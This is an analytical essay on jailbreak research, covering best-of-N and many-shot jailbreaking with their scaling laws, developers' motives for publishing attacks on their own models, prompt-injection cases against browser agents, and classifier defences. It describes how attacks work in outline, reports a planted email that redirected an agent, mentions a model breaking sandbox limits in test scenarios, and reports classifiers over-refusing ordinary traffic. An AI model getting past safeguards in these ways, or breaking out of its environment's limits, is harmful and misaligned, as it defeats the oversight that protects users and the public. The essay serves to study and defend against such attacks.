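The December 2024 version of the paper probably mislabels the models in its main comparison. It lists success rates after 500 attempts of 56% for GPT-4o and 68% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and attributes the 22-fold gain to GPT-4o. The paper's cost figures show 66% for GPT-4o and 57% for Claude, which suggests that the names were swapped. If so, the 22-fold gain belongs to Claude, and plain repetition succeeded on about 2.5% of requests on Claude (56 divided by 22) and about 19% on GPT-4o (68 divided by 3.5). The image comparison has a similar problem, listing 56% for Claude after 500 attempts when the paper elsewhere reports 33%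 after 7,200. These slips make the figures for individual models unreliable but don't change the overall result.

Hughes and colleagues then reran the attack with the randomness of the models' output set to a minimum. For text, the drop in success rate ranged from 0.7 percentage points on Claude 3 Opus to 27.7 on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Varying the prompts was therefore enough to make the attack work, though randomness in the output helped.

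When the researchers sent a successful prompt again, it got a harmful answer an average of only 30% of the time for text, 25% for images and 15% for audio. Hughes and colleagues concluded that the attack exploits randomness rather than reliable weak spots. They also found no pattern in which changes worked, and the models could not tell successful prompts from failed ones.

The conclusion about randomness seems only partly right. If a request first succeeds after 1,000 attempts, its average chance of success per attempt is probably around 0.1%, so a variation that works 30% of the time would be hundreds of times more likely to succeed than average. The 30% figure includes easy requests, so successful prompts for hard requests may work again less often. Even so, some variations probably exploit real weaknesses that the attacker finds by luck.

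### A law for the number of attempts

The success rates followed another power law:

−log(ASR) = *a* × *N*^(−*b*)

ASR is the attack success rate, here the share of requests on which the attack succeeds within *N* attempts. As in the many-shot law, the constant *a* sets the starting resistance and the exponent *b* sets how fast resistance falls as *N* grows.

The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet are enough to estimate *b*. At *N* = 100 the success rate was 41%, and −log(0.41) is about 0.89. At *N* = 10,000 it was 78%, and −log(0.78) is about 0.25. Multiplying the number of attempts by 100 therefore divided the negative log by about 3.6, so 100^*b* = 3.6 and *b* is about 0.28. Multiplying the attempts by 10 divides the negative log by 10^0.28, or about 1.9. At *N* = 1,000 it should be about 0.47, which gives a success rate of about 62%. This estimate uses two reported rates, not the paper's own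 fit, but it is very close to the 62.7% the researchers measured.

By the same arithmetic, a 90% success rate would take about 220,000 attempts, and 95% would take about 3 million. Nobody tested anything close to that many attempts, and the law may not hold that far.

Hughes and colleagues tested the law by fitting it to the first 1,000 attempts and predicting the success rate at 10,000, or at 7,200 for images and audio. The predictions were off by 4.6 percentage points on average, with larger errors for images (6.3) than for text (4.4) or audio (2.5). They were consistently too low for the models that were easiest to break, partly because the method treated any request still unbroken after 1,000 attempts as unbreakable. A corrected version reduced the error for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's text results from 3.3 points to 0.9, but overestimated its image results by 32 points.

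A later paper from Microsoft Research, *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, reports a better way to predict attack success rates. It estimates the rate at 1,000 attempts from only 100, with an average error of 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for the baseline method.

### Where the law comes from

The power law is surprising because, under the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, the chance of failure on any single request shrinks exponentially with more attempts, much faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the best-of-N paper, investigated this in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025). They found that each request in the best-of-N data did follow the exponential curve. The power law appeared only in the average over all requests, because a few very resistant ones kept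 the average success rate down.

For example, suppose a test has two requests, one that succeeds on 10% of attempts and one that succeeds on 0.01%. After 100 attempts, the first has almost certainly succeeded and the second has about a 1% chance of having done so, so the average is about 50%. After 10,000 attempts, the second has a 63% chance and the average is about 82%. Nearly all of that increase comes from the harder request. A real test set has requests at many levels of difficulty, which succeed one after another as the number of attempts grows.

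Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent *b* exactly when the density of requests with success chance *p* is proportional to *p*^(*b* − 1) as *p* approaches zero. For *b* = 0.28, the number of requests falls by about half each time *p* becomes ten times smaller, so very resistant requests are only somewhat less common than moderately resistant ones.

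The exponent therefore depends on the mix of requests in the test set as well as on the model. This may partly explain why Hughes and colleagues found similar exponents for many models, while the constant *a* varied widely. The requests also ranked similarly in difficulty across models, with rank correlations mostly between 0.6 and 0.8, where 1 would mean an identical order.

The explanation also accounts for an exception, Llama 3 8B, a small open model that broke faster than any power law would predict. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the attack succeeded on every request within the allowed number of attempts, so no very resistant requests were left to slow the average.

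The law for many-shot jailbreaking has a similar form, but its variable is the number of examples inside one prompt, while *N* here is the number of separate prompts. Anil and colleagues also took the logarithm of each probability before averaging, whereas Hughes and colleagues averaged first. Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation relies on averaging first, so it does not apply to the many-shot law.

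Two papers from 2026 question whether the best-of-N law is a power law. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adversarial text in the prompt can turn power-law growth into exponential growth, and explains this with a model from the physics of disordered magnets. Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that there is no clean power law and that the exponent rises slowly with the number of attempts. He adds that the apparent switch to exponential growth could be due to the limited number of requests in a test set. That would fit the Llama 3 exception, since a finite list of requests eventually runs out of hard ones.

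If Biroli is right, forecasts from the simple law will be too low when *N* is large, as they were for the models that Hughes and colleagues found easiest to break. His evidence is fairly weak for commercial systems, because it comes from open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and most of his experiments added noise to a model's internal representation of the text instead of changing the text itself. The simple law is a good approximation for commercial systems between 100 and 10,000 attempts, but there is little reason to trust it at 3 million.

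### What a single-attempt refusal rate misses

An attacker who tried each of the 159 requests 100 times on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with random misspellings, would have got harmful answers to 41% of them. Somebody who sent each request only once, in plain English, would have got one harmful answer and might have concluded that the model was very safe.

The single-attempt success rate doesn't show how much repeated attempts help an attacker. One model might answer every harmful request 1% of the time, while another always answers 1% of the requests and never answers the rest. Both have a 1% success rate on single attempts. After 1,000 attempts per request, the first model will have answered almost every request at least once, while the second will still have answered only 1% of them. To tell the two apart, a tester has to try each request many times and look at the results request by request.

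A refusal rate therefore means little to someone worried about determined attackers unless it comes with a number of attempts, though it is still a reasonable measure of what happens when an ordinary user asks once. The best-of-N rates assume that the attacker can keep trying, but a company that noticed thousands of garbled copies of one request coming from one account could close the account.

### Limits of the results

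Google's API offered an optional safety filter for Gemini, which the researchers switched off, reasoning that a real attacker would do the same. That is a fair assumption about an attacker with API access, but it means the Gemini results describe the model without one of its available protections, not every product built on it. This also makes comparisons between Gemini and other companies' models less certain.

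The definition of success was also generous, since even an incomplete answer counted if it contained information relevant to the harmful request. Hughes and colleagues argue that small pieces of harmful information can be useful to an attacker, and they describe most of the successful answers as comprehensive. Still, the definition can matter a lot. In the Cygnet test, the defence cut off about 90% of the answers that the judge flagged as harmful, but only after some harmful information had appeared. A stricter judge, such as the one by Souly and colleagues, might well have given a lower success rate.

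The attack counts as a universal jailbreak, but no single prompt works across many requests, so the attacker has to start a new search for each request. The researchers had little success finding one set of audio changes that would work on many requests.

### Who did the work

"Best-of-N Jailbreaking" was posted on 4 December 2024 with ten authors, three of them from Anthropic. John Hughes, Sara Price and Aengus Lynch led the project. Hughes was at Speechmatics, a speech-recognition company, and at MATS, which trains new AI safety researchers under experienced mentors. Price was at MATS, and Lynch was at MATS and University College London. MATS's page for the paper lists Price and Lynch as fellows but not Hughes, although the paper gives MATS as one of his affiliations. The other four authors came from Stanford, Oxford and MATS.

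Three of the authors, Ethan Perez, Mrinank Sharma and Erik Jones, were from Anthropic. Perez and Sharma were the senior advisers and had also worked on *Many-shot Jailbreaking*. According to the paper's list of contributions, Hughes wrote the original proposal and found that the attack worked on audio and images. Price led the work on the software for the audio and image tests, and Lynch led the text attack and the combinations with other jailbreaks. Perez advised during the first half of the project. Sharma was the main supervisor during the second half and did a significant part of the writing. Jones helped with the power-law analysis.

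Researchers outside Anthropic proposed the project and ran most of the experiments, but they did not work independently of the company. Anthropic gave the three lead authors funding and credits to use its models, and its staff supervised them while they attacked those models. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, also paid for computing, and MATS funded Price for part of the project.

Unlike the many-shot team, Hughes and colleagues used no unreleased helpful-only model and did not retrain any of Anthropic's products. The attack doesn't require a model's weights or internal probabilities, so anyone with a paid account could have run the text experiments. For the experiments on OpenAI's voice interface, OpenAI staff gave the team access and engineering help. In all, the team relied on support from two of the companies whose products it jailbroke.

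Hughes and colleagues published a revised version at NeurIPS in 2025, with Arushi Somani as an eleventh author. In the abstract, they added that the attack is similarly effective against reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem before answering. The headline success rates for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are unchanged.

Hughes and colleagues offered no defence in the paper, but they suggested using the attack to test safeguards, including the classifiers that some companies put around their models, and to generate training data for better ones. They informed other frontier developers before publication through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and released their code. Anthropic's classifiers against universal jailbreaks came later.

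## Why did developers publish attacks on their own models?

In the post that announced their paper in April 2024, Anil and colleagues gave four reasons for making many-shot jailbreaking public:

- They wanted a fix as soon as possible. The attack was hard to stop, and they hoped other researchers would find a defence sooner if they knew about it.
- They wanted AI companies and researchers to share exploits openly. They had already described this one in confidence to academics and to competing companies.
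- They thought somebody else would probably discover the attack soon, if nobody had already. It was very simple, researchers had studied short versions of it, and long context windows were getting a lot of attention.
- They did not think current models posed "truly catastrophic risks". Future models might, so they wanted to work on jailbreaks before then.

These reasons apply to publishing one attack at one time. Anthropic did not promise to publish every weakness it found, and it had left a class of successful attacks out of its 2022 data release. But the reasons are specific enough to compare with what happened later.

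### Faster fixes and the chance of rediscovery

Anthropic briefed other AI developers before it published the paper, so they did not need it to start work on a fix. Publication mainly informed everyone else, including potential attackers and researchers whom Anthropic had not told.

Whether this is a good trade depends on timing. Suppose attackers would discover a method on their own after *a* months, and a fix would take *f* months without publication and *g* months with it. If the developer keeps quiet, attackers can use the method for *f* − *a* months. If it publishes at once, they can use it for *g* months. Publication therefore shortens the exposure only if

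*g* < *f* − *a*

In an invented example, a fix would take 12 months without publication. If attackers would find the method on their own after two months, publishing it shortens the time they can use it before the fix, provided the fix then arrives within ten months. If they would need 11 months, the fix has to arrive within one. The argument that publishing helps by speeding up the fix therefore depends heavily on the prediction that others would soon find the attack. If publication does not speed up the fix at all, its only effect is to give attackers the method earlier than they would have found it.

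There is a fairly good case that *a* was small for many-shot jailbreaking. Anil and colleagues cite two papers from 2023 that had already tried the attack with short prompts, and anyone with a longer context window could have added more examples. Nobody can observe whether someone would have done so independently within months, because the attack has been public since 2 April 2024. The best evidence would be dated notes from people who had found it earlier and kept quiet. Anthropic wrote only that there might have been such people, which suggests it didn't know of any.

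Publishing clearly led to more research on the attack, but there is little evidence either way on whether it led to an earlier fix. Two teams built defences in 2025 and 2026, but one included an author of the original paper, and neither tested its defence on the longest prompts that commercial models accept. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's apparent resistance in the best-of-N tests may reflect progress at Anthropic, but that progress could have come from the company's own work, which did not require publication.

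OpenAI, by contrast, warned in *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) that exposing a little-known jailbreak could speed up misuse, and called for control of information, strict rules on access and responsible disclosure. Anthropic argued that many-shot jailbreaking was close to being common knowledge, so the two companies could accept the same disclosure rule and disagree only about how obscure a given attack is.

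### When the models became more dangerous

The claim that models did not yet pose catastrophic risks was bound to go out of date if models kept improving, and Anthropic was already less confident in it the following year. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, which describes the model's abilities and risks, covers tests of whether the model could help someone obtain a biological weapon. Anthropic could not rule out help at the level it calls ASL-3, so it released the model under the stricter safeguards that its Responsible Scaling Policy sets for that level.

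By 2026 Anthropic was sorting chemical and biological risk into two grades. A model with CB-1 capabilities can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make, obtain and use known weapons. CB-2 concerns new kinds of weapon. Anthropic put Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, at CB-1 but not CB-2, and kept the ASL-3 protections. It had given Mythos 5 the same grade in June, but it called that judgment much less clear than earlier ones and thought the model could, without its safeguards, significantly help well-resourced attackers. It was less worried about a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5, which it expected to be of limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, though it was unsure how much the model might speed up experts' work.

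Cyber risk affected who could use the models. In early 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview but gave the model only to partners doing defensive security work. By November it offered two versions of one underlying model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Fable 5.2 is broadly available and blocks high-risk security tasks, such as writing exploits, along with most biology research. Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards, and organisations generally have to apply for it. In Anthropic's own test, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities.

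A successful jailbreak is therefore much more useful to an attacker than it was in 2024. Getting past the refusals of Claude 2.0 gave an attacker the help of a fairly weak model, while fully getting past Fable's safeguards would give them abilities that Anthropic mostly reserves for organisations it has vetted. Anthropic has acted on this risk. In September 2026 it announced that it had blocked scientists who had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company would delay its next model to strengthen its protections, according to *Anthropic hoãn ra mắt mô hình AI mới* in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô.

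Anthropic made most of these risk assessments itself, and it gains from a reputation for powerful models because it sells a security product built on Mythos. But the safeguards also make its models less useful. Anthropic presented a 55% drop in blocked requests as an improvement in Fable 5.2, presumably because many of the earlier blocks had stopped legitimate work. Since Anthropic accepts this drawback, it probably believes at least part of what it writes about the danger.

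This is consistent with what Anthropic wrote in 2024. It predicted that later models might be dangerous and treated that as a reason to publish early. If attackers will have some months in which a method works, it is better for those months to come while models can do little harm. The same argument is a reason to hold back in 2026, because publishing would give attackers a head start on much more capable models.

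It is hard to tell whether Anthropic held back. Three of its researchers co-wrote the best-of-N paper, and the revised version appeared at NeurIPS in 2025, after Anthropic had put Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. That is only weak evidence that Anthropic was still as willing to publish attacks, because the team had released the attack and its code a year before and could not take them back. Some of what Anthropic published in 2026 is less useful to attackers, because it describes how models behave without explaining how to make them misbehave. For example, Anthropic tested several models in a deliberately weakened environment and reported that the new Mythos 5.2 broke the environment's limits in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

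A proper test would use a dated list of every attack paper by Anthropic's staff, with the age of the model attacked and the amount of detail given. If Anthropic still follows its 2024 reasoning, its papers since 2025 should cover older models or give less detail.

### What other developers published

Anthropic's hope for a culture of open sharing depended on other companies, so their publications are the best evidence on it.

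Microsoft researchers published a paper on a jailbreak called Crescendo on 2 April 2024, the same day as Anthropic's post, according to SC Media's *Microsoft's 'AI Watchdog' defends against new LLM jailbreak method*. Microsoft then described its defences in a post. A few months later, the company announced another jailbreak in *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique*. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues at Meta worked with University College London and Oxford on *Rainbow Teaming* (2024), which describes an automated way of finding many different jailbreaks. In a November 2024 post, OpenAI presented two papers, one on hiring outside experts for red-teaming and one on automating it.

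In 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI wrote about prompt injection, which differs from a jailbreak in who attacks whom. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party attacks the user by hiding instructions in an email or web page that the model reads while working for the user. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) summarises *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, a longer paper by 14 of the company's researchers (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) is about Atlas, a web browser in which a model can click and type on the user's behalf.

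| Publication | Weakness | Models attacked | Who was warned | Fix announced | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Crescendo, 2024 | A jailbreak spread over several messages | The best-known models of the time | Other AI companies | Filters that check whole conversations, a separate monitoring system, updates to Copilot | A commitment to share information on new threats |
| Microsoft, Skeleton Key, 2024 | A jailbreak that replaces refusals with a warning and an answer | Seven models from Meta, Google, OpenAI, Mistral, Anthropic and Cohere | The affected companies | Filters in Microsoft's Azure cloud service, updates to Copilot | To let customers plan and test for the attack |
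| Samvelyan and colleagues (Meta), 2024 | Many jailbreaks, found automatically | Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral 7B, Vicuna | No warning mentioned in the abstract | Further training on the prompts found | Earlier methods found too narrow a range of attacks |
| OpenAI, automated red-teaming, 2024 | Varied jailbreaks, found automatically | OpenAI's own, with ChatGPT as the example | No warning mentioned in the post | Use of the attacks in training and tests | Stronger red-teaming methods and safer AI |
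| Google DeepMind, Gemini, 2025 | Indirect prompt injection | Gemini | No warning mentioned in the post | Further training for Gemini 2.5, with other layers of protection | To explain its defences and recommend harder tests |
| OpenAI, Atlas, 2025 | Prompt injection against a browser agent | ChatGPT Atlas | No warning mentioned in the post | A retrained model and stronger safeguards, already released | To help users and researchers understand the attacks |

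Skeleton Key hardly counts as an attack on a developer's own model. Microsoft listed seven models that complied fully with requests on subjects such as explosives and biological weapons, and all seven came from other companies. OpenAI's GPT-4 mostly resisted. Microsoft also updated its Copilot assistants, so they were presumably vulnerable too, but it gave no results for them.

The publications only partly support Anthropic's hope. Microsoft told other companies about both of its jailbreaks, and the best-of-N team shared its attack with them through the Frontier Model Forum, so private warnings between companies were probably routine by the end of 2024. Anthropic's post probably didn't cause this, because Microsoft must have found Crescendo before 2 April and university teams were already warning companies in 2023.

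Companies also published lessons that other companies could apply without access to Copilot or Gemini. Crescendo was hard to filter because each message looked harmless on its own, but Microsoft reported that showing an existing filter the whole conversation made the attack much less effective. Google DeepMind found that several defences did well against fixed attacks but much worse against attacks that adapted to them, and concluded that tests with fixed attacks give a "false sense of security".

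OpenAI described roughly how it searched for attacks on Atlas's browser agent, but outside researchers could not repeat the search. OpenAI trained a language model to attack the agent and let it try out each attack in a simulator first. The attacking model could read the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to outsiders, and OpenAI presented this access as an advantage over real attackers. It showed one result, in which a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation letter to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI promised to "share what we can", a weaker aim than the open exchange Anthropic had described. Anthropic had not fully met that aim either, since it did not release the data and code for many-shot jailbreaking.

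A company's likely motive also depends on which weakness it writes about. Jailbreaking a model to plan a crime usually harms strangers to the company, whereas planting an instruction that makes a browser agent send money or forward tax documents harms a customer. A company has an ordinary commercial reason to protect its customers and to tell them it is doing so. The posts on Gemini and Atlas can therefore be sincere about safety without being evidence of much public spirit.

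### Motives the companies did not state

Companies seldom reveal their internal arguments about publication. Most of what follows is inference from what they published and when.

OpenAI came close to saying that it was concerned about its reputation. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists "enhancing public trust and the legitimacy of AI risk assessments" among the benefits of red-teaming. This is a benefit of testing, not of publishing the results, but testing can only increase the public's trust in the company if the public hears about it.

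Publishing an attack can also embarrass the developer, and Anthropic had counted bad press among the risks of its 2022 release. Reporting results for an older model limits the embarrassment. Anthropic had launched the Claude 3 family by the time the many-shot paper appeared, so the worst figures, for Claude 2.0, described an outgoing product. The delay may not have been deliberate, since research takes months. A company that cared mainly about its image would publish attacks it could already stop. Anthropic admitted that it could not yet stop this one, which suggests that it wanted help.

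OpenAI published its Atlas attack after releasing a fix, which is consistent with responsible disclosure but does not rule out other motives. In October 2025, two months before the post, Fortune (2025) reported that several social media users had shown successful prompt injections against Atlas. OpenAI may have wanted to answer that publicity by showing that it could find attacks first. It claimed that its automated attacker had found strategies absent from outside reports, which would be a good reason to publish if true. Knowing when OpenAI found those strategies and when it decided to write about them would help clarify its motives.

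There is more direct evidence of marketing at Microsoft. A writer at the news site DailyAI called the Skeleton Key research partly an opportunity to advertise the company's new safety features for Azure. Microsoft's post does read like advertising in places, and much of its advice describes Microsoft products, including paid filters and monitoring tools. However, customers who build on Azure need to know which of its protections work against a new attack, and the post also offers free help, such as an update to PyRIT, Microsoft's open tool for red-teaming. Largely the same text serves as both advice and advertising. Microsoft's customers were also the people most likely to need the advice, so a sales motive does not make its stated motive false.

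Recruitment is a plausible motive, but there is almost no evidence for it. Many researchers want to publish, and a company that lets them can probably hire people who would otherwise stay at universities. The best-of-N project also let Anthropic's staff work with promising researchers before hiring came up. If recruitment mattered, there should be signs of it in hiring records, in what companies told job candidates about publication, and in internal arguments by managers that attack papers attract staff. Such signs would be only weak evidence against the stated reasons, since a company can use good safety research to attract people who care about safety.

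### Regulation and the appearance of control

Publication can influence regulation by helping a company argue either that voluntary measures work or that governments should step in.

OpenAI's case fits the first better. In its November 2024 post, OpenAI said it had joined other leading developers "last July" in a commitment to invest in red-teaming, probably referring to the voluntary commitments that developers made to the US government in July 2023. OpenAI (2025) cited the post in an update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The company plainly used the research as evidence that it was keeping its promises. The claim that it published the papers to discourage binding rules goes further and is an inference. That inference would be stronger if OpenAI's lobbyists had used the papers to oppose a particular law.

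However, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has recently called for stricter rules. An ninh Thủ đô reported that he wants the US government to have the power to stop the development of models that are too powerful for their developers to control. Many-shot jailbreaking could support that position because it shows how safety training fails, while a similar paper from another company could support an argument that developers are coping well. A paper's content is therefore poor evidence of political motive. Letters to legislators and records of meetings would be better evidence.

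A related suspicion is that companies publish attacks to make the problem look manageable. Their announcements tend to pair a worrying result with a reassuring one. Anthropic highlighted the one defence that had nearly stopped many-shot jailbreaking, and Microsoft announced Crescendo alongside a defence against prompt injection that it said cut success rates from over 20% to below what it could detect. Readers may well remember the defences better than the attacks, although neither announcement establishes how well the defence would work against an attacker who adapts to it.

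But the companies also admitted what they could not do. OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved", and Google DeepMind wrote that no model is completely immune. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) makes the same point about Google's office software. A company that only wanted to reassure people would be unlikely to volunteer this. *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) starts from OpenAI's admission and cites experts who called the risks "a feature not a bug".

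A more modest version of the suspicion is still plausible. If a weakness is permanent but a company can limit it through constant work, people can keep using the product and have a reason to stay with a company that does that work. Google says its layers of protection make attacks harder and more expensive, and OpenAI describes a cycle of finding and patching attacks. This view of the problem may be correct, but it is also convenient for the companies. Readers can check it by seeing whether the companies publish how often attacks succeed after each round of patches, including the rounds that went badly.

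### Attacks on rivals' models

Developers could also use attack papers to draw attention to competitors' weaknesses. Anil and colleagues attacked competitors' models, and in their abstract they name Google DeepMind and OpenAI among the companies that had recently introduced longer context windows. But they name Anthropic in the same sentence, and they took most of their detailed results from Claude. A company that wanted mainly to hurt its rivals would have taken more of those results from its rivals' models. Testing several companies' models also has a scientific purpose, since it shows whether a weakness is general.

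Meta's comparison is more favorable to its own models. After 2,000 rounds of automated search, about 92% of the prompts that Samvelyan and colleagues had collected against small Llama models worked, compared with 98% for Mistral 7B and Vicuna. They described the Llama models as the most robust. The difference is small, and GPT-4, which they used to judge success, agreed with human raters on only 81% of a sample of answers, about as often as the humans agreed with each other. Still, reporting a success rate of over 90% against Llama would be a strange way to advertise its safety.

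Skeleton Key is the strongest candidate for a competitive motive, because Microsoft named six other companies and published no figures for its own assistants. But Microsoft's commercial interests were mixed, since two of the seven models came from OpenAI, whose models it sold through Azure. Microsoft also warned all the affected companies before it published. The case for a competitive motive would be much stronger if Copilot did as badly as the others before the update and Microsoft left it off the list to protect its image.

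The attacks that these companies decided not to publish would be the most useful evidence about their motives. If a company mostly withheld methods that could cause serious harm or had no fix yet, its decisions would match the cautious reasons it gives in public. If it mostly withheld attacks that worked better on its own products than on its competitors', concern for its reputation would be the better explanation. To check, an outsider would need the company's internal list of findings, with the date and reason for each decision.

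## Did the attacks come with fixes that the developers controlled?

Neither of the two best-known attack papers came with a finished fix. Anthropic announced many-shot jailbreaking in April 2024 with defences it didn't name, and the best-of-N team offered none that December. But in January 2025, some of the same researchers published a much stronger defence based on safeguard classifiers, separate models that screen prompts or answers and block harmful ones. Anthropic runs these classifiers on its own servers, so outsiders can attack them but can't examine them.

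### What came with each attack

In their April 2024 announcement, Anil and colleagues wrote that they had "implemented mitigations on our systems", but they didn't say which, so readers couldn't tell whether Claude already used the warning text that had cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. Anyone who runs a model can use this method by adding a warning to the prompt.

Hughes and colleagues had no defence to offer when they published the best-of-N paper. A reader soon asked online whether any defence changed the exponent of the power law, which retraining had failed to do for many-shot jailbreaking. Hughes replied that circuit breakers seemed to change it a little and that he expected classifiers on prompts and answers to change it significantly. He wrote that studying this was "the work we plan to do next".

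Some of the team had already built a classifier. *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) appeared in the same month as the best-of-N paper and shares six of its ten authors with it. It deals only with bomb-making. Wang and colleagues reported only partial progress even on that subject, and called the broader problem open. Anthropic helped fund this project too.

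A different team also published a defence against Best-of-N jailbreaking within three months. *Defense Against the Dark Prompts* (2025) proposes an evaluation agent that checks each prompt and blocks adversarial ones before they reach the model. This approach does not require a frontier developer's permission.

### A defence that learns from a few attacks

A month before the best-of-N paper, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) assumed in *Rapid Response* that no defence stops every jailbreak. They proposed that companies watch for new jailbreaks and then quickly block the whole family of attacks each one belongs to.

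They tested this on six published attack methods, including many-shot jailbreaking and Microsoft's Crescendo and Skeleton Key. They gave the defence one or more successful examples of each method, and a language model then tried to write 1,000 variations per method, aimed at different harmful requests. In the most successful of five approaches, the researchers used these variations and harmless prompts to retrain Llama Guard 2, a safeguard classifier that anyone can download from Meta. The retrained classifier screened the prompts sent to GPT-4o and two small open models.

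After a single example of each method, the retrained classifier cut the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% for new attacks of the same kind, and by 93.6% for altered versions it had not seen. Retraining without the variations left about 12% of attacks successful across both kinds of test, compared with about 1.3% with the full set.

The classifier's refusal rate on harmless prompts barely rose, although Peng and colleagues point out that it had trained on prompts from the same collection they used to measure this. The attack results may also overstate its performance, because the harmful requests came from AdvBench, which Souly and colleagues had found repetitive. The training and test requests were different, but some were probably near-duplicates, so the classifier may have learned to recognize the subjects of the requests as well as the attack methods.

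The approach also depends on somebody noticing a successful jailbreak. Peng and colleagues accept that it may not be enough where a single harmful answer could do great damage, and that attackers who know about it might design attacks that evade it.

Rapid response is the least proprietary of Anthropic's defences. Peng and colleagues released the attacks, defences and test code, and anyone who offers a service built on an open-weight model could use them. The ability to spot new attacks is harder to share, because only the company that runs a service sees its traffic.

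### From a list of rules to a classifier

Rapid response needs an example of an attack. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, instead trained classifiers to recognise forbidden subjects, however a user might ask about them. They began with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted content. In their example for chemical weapons, explaining school chemistry is permitted and acquiring restricted chemicals is not. They turned the list into a safeguard in five steps:

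1. The researchers write the harmful and harmless categories. The harmless ones matter a great deal, because they teach the classifier where the boundary lies.
2. An unreleased helpful-only model writes questions that cover the categories, followed by harmful and harmless answers. Another model filters out accidental refusals.
3. Automated tools translate, paraphrase and otherwise disguise this material, including with known jailbreaks, so that the classifier sees the same subjects in many forms.
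4. The researchers fine-tune two language models on the labelled results, together with ordinary harmless text. One becomes an input classifier, which reads the prompt. The other becomes an output classifier, which reads the answer as the main model writes it.
5. They set thresholds, the scores above which the system blocks a prompt or stops an answer. For the version meant for practical use, they chose the pair of thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false refusals below fixed limits.

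The output classifier has the harder job, because it has to judge an answer before the answer is complete. Each training example has one label, *y*, which is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. After each token *t*, the classifier produces a probability *p*ₜ that the complete answer will be harmful. Training minimises

loss = *λ* × *L*(next token) + Σₜ BCE(*y*, *p*ₜ)

BCE is binary cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as *p*ₜ moves away from the correct label. *L*(next token) is the usual penalty for predicting text badly. It helps keep the classifier from losing what it learned about language, and *λ* sets the weight of this second penalty.

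At the start of training, *p*ₜ is the score at the current token. It gradually becomes the highest score so far, which matches how the classifier is used, since one score above the threshold ends the answer and later harmless text can't undo that. In an automated test of about 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, the classifier let harmful information through before stopping the answer in 1.17% of cases.

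### The 2025 tests

Sharma and colleagues ran their main test through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report weaknesses. They invited 405 people, and about 183 actively took part. Participants tried to get a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A complete success meant getting answers to all ten with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gave.

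Nobody managed it in an estimated 4,720 hours of effort (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), a figure the researchers based on usage logs and participants' own reports. Of 113 submitted reports, nine contained answers to more than six questions at the half-detail standard. When the answers had to match an unguarded model's level of detail, the most successful participant answered only six questions across all their reports. One report had seemed to be a complete success, but a software fault had let participants see up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged an answer.

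Participants mostly exploited the grading, either by rewording questions until they were nearly harmless or by producing very long answers that earned points through length. Many-shot jailbreaking was not among the successful methods. This is fairly good evidence that the classifiers stopped it, since it was well known by then and participants could win up to $15,000.

On a sample of the participants' prompts, ordinary safety training barely lowered the success rate, from about 16% for a helpful-only model to 14% for a safety-trained one. Adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%, and using both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. These are rates per attempt, so, as with best-of-N jailbreaking, they are a poor guide to how often an attacker who keeps trying would succeed.

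But this prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a real product. Sharma and colleagues therefore built a cheaper version on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, with a constitution that covered only chemical weapons. In automated tests using jailbreaks left out of the training data, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to below 5%. They raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in 5,000 Claude.ai conversations and added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Nearly all the extra cost came from reading prompts, which averaged about 19,300 tokens, compared with about 600 for answers.

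Chemists would have noticed the classifiers more than other users would. The system wrongly blocked 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, but only 1.5% of the chemistry questions in an easier set. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes.

The two main results come from different systems. The system that withstood thousands of hours of human attack refused nearly half of all traffic, while the system with few false refusals was tested only against automated attacks. Sharma and colleagues disclose this, but a reader of the abstract could easily miss it.

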